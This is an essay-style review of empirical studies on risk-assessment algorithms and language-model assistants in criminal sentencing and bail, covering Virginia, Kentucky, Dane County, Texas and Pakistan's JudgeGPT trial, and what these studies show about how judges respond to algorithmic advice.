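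Designers could avoid deciding what punishment is for by training a program to predict what judges in that country would consider proportionate, since judges pass sentences without settling that question. The program would be as harsh as the judges, however, and it would make sentences easier to increase. A government that wanted to look tough could lengthen every burglar's sentence overnight by changing one number. At present it has to rely on hundreds of judges, some of whom will find reasons to be lenient.

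Dana herself might still prefer the program. Suppose she can choose between a judge who will listen to her and then impose anything from 6 to 30 months, and a program that will certainly impose 18 months. If she has children and needs to arrange their care, the program is a sensible choice. It's difficult to insist that respecting her as a moral agent requires sending her before a judge when she has thought about it and would rather not go.

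Her choice wouldn't answer every objection, because role-reversibility is supposed to be a feature of democratic government and one defendant can't waive it for everyone else. But the conversation that Duff describes is at least partly for her benefit, and defendants already give up something as important as a trial when they plead guilty. Courts could offer automated sentencing as an option and keep a judge for anyone who asked, as England does for some offences that don't carry prison. They would have to make sure that asking for a judge didn't lead to a longer sentence. In the United States, very few defendants insist on a trial, and those who do often get longer sentences than those who plead guilty.

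## Do algorithmic recommendations change what judges decide?

In the courts studied, risk scores are advice that judges are free to ignore. The studies can show whether this advice changes judges' decisions, but none of them tests automated sentencing. The closest they come is a simulation of what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice.

Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists 27 American states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and six more where at least one county uses or allows it. Very few of these places have checked whether it changed sentences, and the best evidence comes from Virginia.

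### Virginia's tick-box

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used a risk score to pick them. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) measured the effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 draft of the same article describes how the instrument works. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up points for the offence, sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the 9 added for having been locked up as an adult five or more times. The score applies to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's guidelines already recommend jail or prison. If the total falls below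 a cutoff, the official ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The judge can find the score by turning the pages, but the form doesn't give the percentage of people with that score who reoffend.

People one point below the cutoff differ very little from people one point above it, except that only those below get a tick. Any sudden jump in sentences at that score is good evidence of the tick's effect. Among 9,404 people scored in the first two years, those just above the cutoff got sentences about 1.75 months longer than those just below, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from about 0.2 to 3.3 months. According to the 2019 draft, people just above the cutoff were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

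So judges did respond to the recommendation. That doesn't mean sentences fell overall, because the judges could have been harsher to people without a tick. To find out, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whom the tool covered with offenders whom it didn't:

effect = (covered, after − covered, before) − (not covered, after − not covered, before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change common to both groups, such as a general increase in harshness. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the draft found no sign that their trends had been diverging beforehand.

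The comparison covers nearly 65,000 felony cases over four years. Among the people the tool covered, the share going to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point from about 79 percent, and the average sentence rose by 0.2 months. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so the reform had no detectable effect on the number of prison beds used, which it was meant to reduce.

According to the draft's figures, after the tool was introduced, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. Officially, the tool could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a warning. As a result, the time added to high-risk defendants' sentences roughly offset the time cut from those of low-risk defendants.

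### Who got more or less than the score suggested

In the first years, judges followed 44 percent of the recommendations to keep someone out of custody, so most of the people who received one still went to jail or prison. Magistrates in Sabah and Sarawak followed the Malaysian sentencing tool somewhat less often.

Stevenson and Doleac looked for patterns in how judges departed from the score by comparing defendants with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Defendants under 23 got sentences about 23 percent shorter than older ones, and women got sentences about 12 percent shorter than men. Unemployed and married defendants got sentences 7 or 8 percent shorter than others, while Black defendants got sentences about 12 percent longer.

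The judges' leniency toward young defendants is hard to explain as a mistake about risk. Experienced judges know that young offenders reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, whereas the tool counted it against the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac think the judges had a different goal from the tool's designers, which seems right. The longer sentences for Black defendants look much more like bias, although facts missing from the data could explain some of the gap.

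None of this depends on meeting the defendant, since age, sex, race and employment can all appear in a file. The score, the guidelines, these personal facts and the identity of the judge together account for about 39 percent of the variation in sentences. The other 61 percent must include the effects of plea bargain terms, details of the crime and luck, along with any effect of the defendant's demeanour or anything else the judge saw in court.

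Some of the responses to Virginia's risk score, and some of the leniency towards young defendants, may come from prosecutors rather than judges. About nine in ten of the state's felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the prosecutor has often agreed the sentence in advance, expecting a judge to approve it. The risk score is available during those negotiations.

Despite the judges' leniency, the tool increased young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by about 4 percentage points, and their sentences by almost a month, relative to older defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants didn't detectably change, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a relative increase of up to about 13 percent in Black defendants' sentences. Virginia's sentencing was already unequal by race, so a tool that treated Black defendants worse than white ones could leave the gap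 roughly unchanged.

### What if the judges had obeyed?

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated full compliance by replacing scored defendants' sentences with those the recommendation implied. For someone facing years in prison, "alternative punishment" could mean probation or a shorter time in jail, so they tried several versions. The last column shows how much worse each version is for defendants under 23 than for older ones.

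| Low-risk defendants get | Everyone else gets | Change in share going to jail or prison | Extra change for under-23s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No custody | Their actual sentence | −19 points | +12 points |
| No custody if facing jail, 12 months if facing prison | Their actual sentence | −7 points | +8 points |
| No custody if facing jail, 12 months if facing prison | The average for their score and guideline sentence | +5 points | +11 points |
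| No custody | The average for their score and guideline sentence | −7 points | +16 points |

The odd result in the third row probably comes from the averaging. If eight out of ten similar people went to jail for ten months and the other two got probation, the average is eight months, so the simulation sends all ten to jail. The other rows support the article's main conclusion that obeying the tool would have reduced incarceration but left young defendants worse off. In every version, they would have fared much worse than under real judges, where the extra change was about 4 points.

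In the simplest version, sentences for Black defendants would also have risen by about 18 percent relative to those for white defendants, but the effect shrinks or disappears in the other versions.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes another drawback from the published article, "a small increase in recidivism". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, for this estimate, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges locked up the more dangerous people at each score, strictly following the algorithm would have led to more crime than the simulation suggests.

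This simulation is the closest the evidence comes to automated sentencing, but it still falls some way short. It covers only nonviolent offenders in one state 20 years ago, and it can't show how prosecutors and defence lawyers would have bargained if they had known that the score would decide the sentence.

### Why reoffending didn't fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction in crime, although moving custody from low-risk to high-risk people should prevent some even if the total amount of custody stays the same. The share of covered offenders with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When they counted the three years from release instead, the rise was 1.6 points and harder to dismiss as chance, but they tried so many measures that one was likely to stand out by chance.

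Part of their explanation is that judges are lenient toward young people. If judges won't lock up the group most likely to reoffend, a tool that relies heavily on age can have little effect.

Another part of the explanation is that the tool doesn't predict very well. Its accuracy score was 0.579, where guessing would give 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac trained a more flexible model on far more information, including race, and it reached only 0.591, so the crudeness of a points table doesn't explain the low score. They point out that everyone in the sample had committed a fairly minor nonviolent felony, which left few of the easy comparisons that raise other instruments' scores.

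By a rough calculation, the tool could have prevented little crime. In the draft, the riskiest tenth of defendants who stayed out of custody had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher over three years than the safest tenth, or about 0.4 points a month. The tool changed sentences by around a month at most. If 100 people in the safest tenth had each served a month less and 100 in the riskiest tenth had each served a month more, that would have prevented less than half a conviction, which is too small an effect for the study to detect. We should therefore expect no detectable gain even if the tool worked as designed and the judges cooperated.

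Prison doesn't seem to have cancelled out the benefit by making people more likely to reoffend. The draft reports that people just above the cutoff, who spent more time in prison, were less likely to face a new felony charge over the next seven years, though the result for new convictions was unclear.

The judges' interest in the tool also faded. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, then shrank, and in most later periods was hard to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges kept out of custody fell from 45 to 50 percent in the early years to 35 to 40 percent later. Perhaps the training wore off, or perhaps judges tried the tool and decided that they learned nothing new from it. One Virginia judge said "I also don't go to psychics" when explaining his approach to the scores, in interviews by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan that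 the draft quotes.

A second study of Virginia is more favourable to the tool. Yi-Jen Ho and colleagues examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. A recommendation for alternative punishment made drug offenders 16 percent more likely to avoid custody, compared with 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. This is consistent with what Stevenson and Doleac found at the cutoff, and also with their finding of no change overall, because it covers defendants who received the recommendation and leaves out those who were sentenced more harshly for not having one.

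The university also reports that 14 percent of people reoffended when the tool and the judge both favoured an alternative, compared with about 26 percent when the tool recommended one and the judge chose custody. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending, but the figures don't establish this. The gap could also arise if judges used information the tool lacked and rejected its advice for people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested. Those people would reoffend more often whatever their sentence.

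Ho's finding on race is more worrying. Judges treated Black and white defendants about equally on the score alone, but when the tool recommended an alternative, they were less willing to grant it to Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer as a result.

### Ignored in Pennsylvania, misread on paper

Virginia's judges used their tool at first, but the Pennsylvania judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) overwhelmingly ignored theirs. The researcher spoke to 23 judges and other court officials about a newly introduced sentencing instrument, which the judges described as "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The study attributes the judges' disregard for the instrument to how the courts are organised, including differences in local practice between counties, rather than to fear or distrust of algorithms.

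Real defendants differ in so many ways that field studies can't easily show how a score affects a judge's thinking, but an experiment can hold the case fixed. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave 340 judges a written case and varied whether it included risk information and whether the defendant was relatively poor or well off. They wanted to know whether the information would affect the two defendants differently, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

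Risk information made judges less likely to imprison the well-off defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one. Both versions described the same crime and the same level of risk, so the judges must have interpreted the score differently depending on whether the defendant was well-off or poor. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Another possibility is that judges see poverty as an excuse when thinking about blame but as a sign of danger when thinking about risk, and that the score shifted their attention from blame to risk.

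Real sentences in Virginia seem to show the opposite, since unemployed defendants got slightly lighter sentences than others with the same score. But Virginia's tool had already added points for being unemployed, so the judges may only have been offsetting some of those points. The experiment also has the usual weakness that no one went to prison as a result. Still, it shows quite well that a score isn't a neutral fact that every judge simply adds to the rest of the file.

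### Twenty-two studies added together

The most encouraging results come from a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. It combined 22 studies of what happened when authorities adopted risk assessment tools. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower.

Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening. If half of all defendants would normally be locked up, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 0.63 gives 0.63 to 1, or about 39 percent. If 30 percent would normally reoffend, an odds ratio of 0.85 lowers that to about 27 percent. A fall from 50 to 39 percent would be a large success for almost any prison reform, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call both reductions small.

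This effect is uncertain because Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall evidence as weak. A county that adopts a risk tool has often decided to lock up fewer people, and may be paying for drug treatment and retraining its staff at the same time. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these changes to the tool. The more careful comparison in Virginia found no such effect, although a result from one state can't refute 22 studies of different tools.

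Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles on whether such tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently. They found little evidence of different effects and noted the same shortage of good studies.

### A coin toss in Dane County

Bail is easier to study. Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, which nobody seems to have done for sentencing scores. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported on the trial to the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*.

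The tool was the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail instrument, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A separate set of rules turned these scores into a recommendation. Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return, and could ignore the printout. Researchers followed each defendant for two years.

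Random numbering avoids much of the selective-labels problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and judges release 700 in each without cash bail. Of those 700, 90 get into trouble when judges have the printout and 110 when they don't. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would cause trouble if released, even though nobody knows that number. The judges with the printout must therefore have demanded cash from about 20 more of these people and about 20 fewer of the others.

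In the 1,891 cases analysed, judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it about 70 percent of the time, but they made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who didn't see it. This was true for men and women and for different racial groups.

The 70 percent figure overstates the tool's influence. Judges who never saw the printout would also have agreed with it in many cases, since they had the same criminal record in front of them. Agreement in any one case therefore doesn't show that the judge followed the advice.

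A null result from a trial of this size rules out a large effect, but not a small and useful one. With about 945 people in each group and an outcome rate of roughly 30 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points. A tool that cut misconduct from 30 percent to 28 would be well worth using, but the trial would probably not have detected the change.

The same judges also handled cases with and without the tool. If reading the printouts changed how they thought about risk, they may have applied that thinking to cases without a printout, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to advice in different ways, and shows how these responses can distort a trial's estimate of the tool's effect.

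*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judges' decisions with those the tool would have made on its own. The tool did worse, and would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model used in place of the judge also made more mistakes than the judges, though newer models might do better.

This seems to conflict with the study by Angelova and colleagues, in which 90 percent of bail judges did worse than an algorithm. But that study compares the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, so it tests which is better at ranking people by risk. The Dane County comparison evaluates the tool's actual recommendations, including its cutoff for recommending cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still be too strict, in which case the county could improve it by moving the cutoff.

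Four counties in Utah have since held a second trial of the same instrument. The judges there worked online from a file containing the charges, the police officer's account and any criminal history they chose to look up. The score was included at random. *Triage Score* (2026) notes that the researchers could see everything the judge saw, which makes the score's effect unusually easy to isolate. Demeanour could not influence the judges, since they had only the file. If scores help more in Utah than in Dane County, one explanation would be that the hearing in Dane County already gives judges much of the information the score provides.

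### A recommendation as cover

The Dane County judges got the scores and the recommendation on the same printout, so the trial can't show which of the two mattered. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated their effects using a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received lenient recommendations in some cases but not in others. Two defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation have almost the same score, so the judge learns almost the same thing about their risk. If the judge treats them very differently, the recommendation must be the cause.

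In these marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent, even though it added hardly any information. Albright's explanation is that judges have less reason to fear blame when they follow a lenient recommendation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the newspapers, which almost never happens to a judge who jails a harmless person. If the release goes wrong, the judge can point to the recommendation.

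Judges in Virginia gave Stevenson and Doleac the same explanation, and it may solve a puzzle about the state's other risk tool, which covers sex offenders. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* describes a tool that could only push sentences up, by raising the top of the recommended range by as much as 300 percent for people with high scores. Sentences for sexual assault did rise sharply, but sentences for rape fell.

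For sexual assault there is a simple explanation, because the score also fed into the recommended sentence itself. For rape the score could only raise the recommended maximum, so the fall is surprising. The 2019 draft calls its explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in American attack ads in the 1980s. It proposes that judges could cite a rapist's low score to defend a shorter sentence. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly, and the judges may instead have learned from the tool that some of these men were less dangerous than they had assumed. That alternative is less convincing because the tool gave only a ranking, without rates of reoffending.

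Cover makes leniency safer for the judge but doesn't make the judge better at spotting risk. That is good if fear was causing needless detention, and bad if it was keeping dangerous people in jail. Cover could also work alongside demeanour, since a judge who is moved by an apology but afraid to act on it might do so once the score is low. This would appear in the data as obedience to the algorithm.

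Albright also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some judges followed the advice more than others. This can happen without any judge treating people differently by race. For example, if judges in mostly white rural counties accept nearly every lenient recommendation, while those in cities with more Black defendants accept half, white defendants across the state gain more. Such an effect was possible in Kentucky because rural defendants had been about 8 percentage points more likely than others to stay in jail before trial, according to a study quoted in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*.

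### Why the totals barely move

One recommendation can raise leniency by 40 percent, yet whole court systems hardly change, partly because the increase applies only to marginal cases. If 100 of 1,000 defendants are marginal and judges would be lenient to 40 of them without advice, a 40 percent increase brings that number to 56. The 16 additional people who benefit are 1.6 percent of all defendants. The other 900 cases are so clear that the recommendation matches what the judge was already going to do.

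Small gains can also cancel out. In Virginia, the leniency to people with a tick came with harshness to people without one.

Risk scores may also change judges' bail decisions with little effect on how many defendants are released. In Kentucky, which Stevenson and Doleac (2018) study alongside Virginia, judges set money bail much less often after the state required them to consider risk scores. The share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, because those who could have paid bail would have been released anyway. The effect then wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

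Similar effects faded faster in Texas. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) studied a large county that introduced risk assessment overnight, which let them compare defendants from just before and just after the change. Release without payment rose by 6.5 percent and detention before trial fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime by people awaiting trial didn't increase, though there were some signs that nonviolent crime did.

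The Texas policy would have looked like a success after six weeks, which is a reason to be wary of pilot schemes, since they usually end before the novelty wears off. People who worry that judges will come to defer to machines can take some comfort, because judges in these places deferred less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw the same conclusion, though nearly all of the evidence concerns simple points tables in American courts. Judges might find a fluent, well-argued opinion from a language model much harder to dismiss than a nine-item checklist.

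Laboratory experiments suggest that people rarely change their minds when shown only a score. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but much worse than the algorithm alone, apparently because they kept replacing its advice with their own worse guesses.

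### Advice from language models

Research on language models and sentencing has mostly left out their use as advisers to judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences chosen by models with those given by real judges. Every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct sentence. The result is better evidence of consistency. If three judges give 12, 24 and 36 months, a program that always gives 24 matches their average exactly, even if all three judges were far too harsh. The comparison also doesn't show what a judge would do with a model's suggestion.

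The largest trial of a language model in real courts took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on the country's statutes and case law, and randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first group got the assistant and training in how to use it, the second got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with tools like ChatGPT beforehand.

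Judges who had the right training used the assistant about four times as much as those who had only the general course. The court records count cases by district, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer of these judges. A district with a typical number of them resolved 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, an increase of 6.3 percent over the average. Appeals fell slightly, and another language model rated the quality of the written judgments slightly higher.

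This is strong evidence that the assistant helped courts get through their work. It does not show whether the assistant changed what judges decided, because the main outcomes were the number of cases resolved, appeals and writing. Sentences could have become longer, shorter or more alike without affecting any of these. The number of appeals is an especially weak check on criminal sentences, since a defendant may accept a harsh sentence to avoid the cost of an appeal.

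Based on the chat logs, most judges appear to have used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, rather than to ask for a verdict. The training further encouraged them to use it for improving and summarising text. A judge who has already chosen a three-year sentence and asks the assistant to tidy the reasons hasn't taken its advice on the sentence. But asking it which earlier cases are similar may let it choose the comparison, which could change the sentence even if the program never recommends a number.
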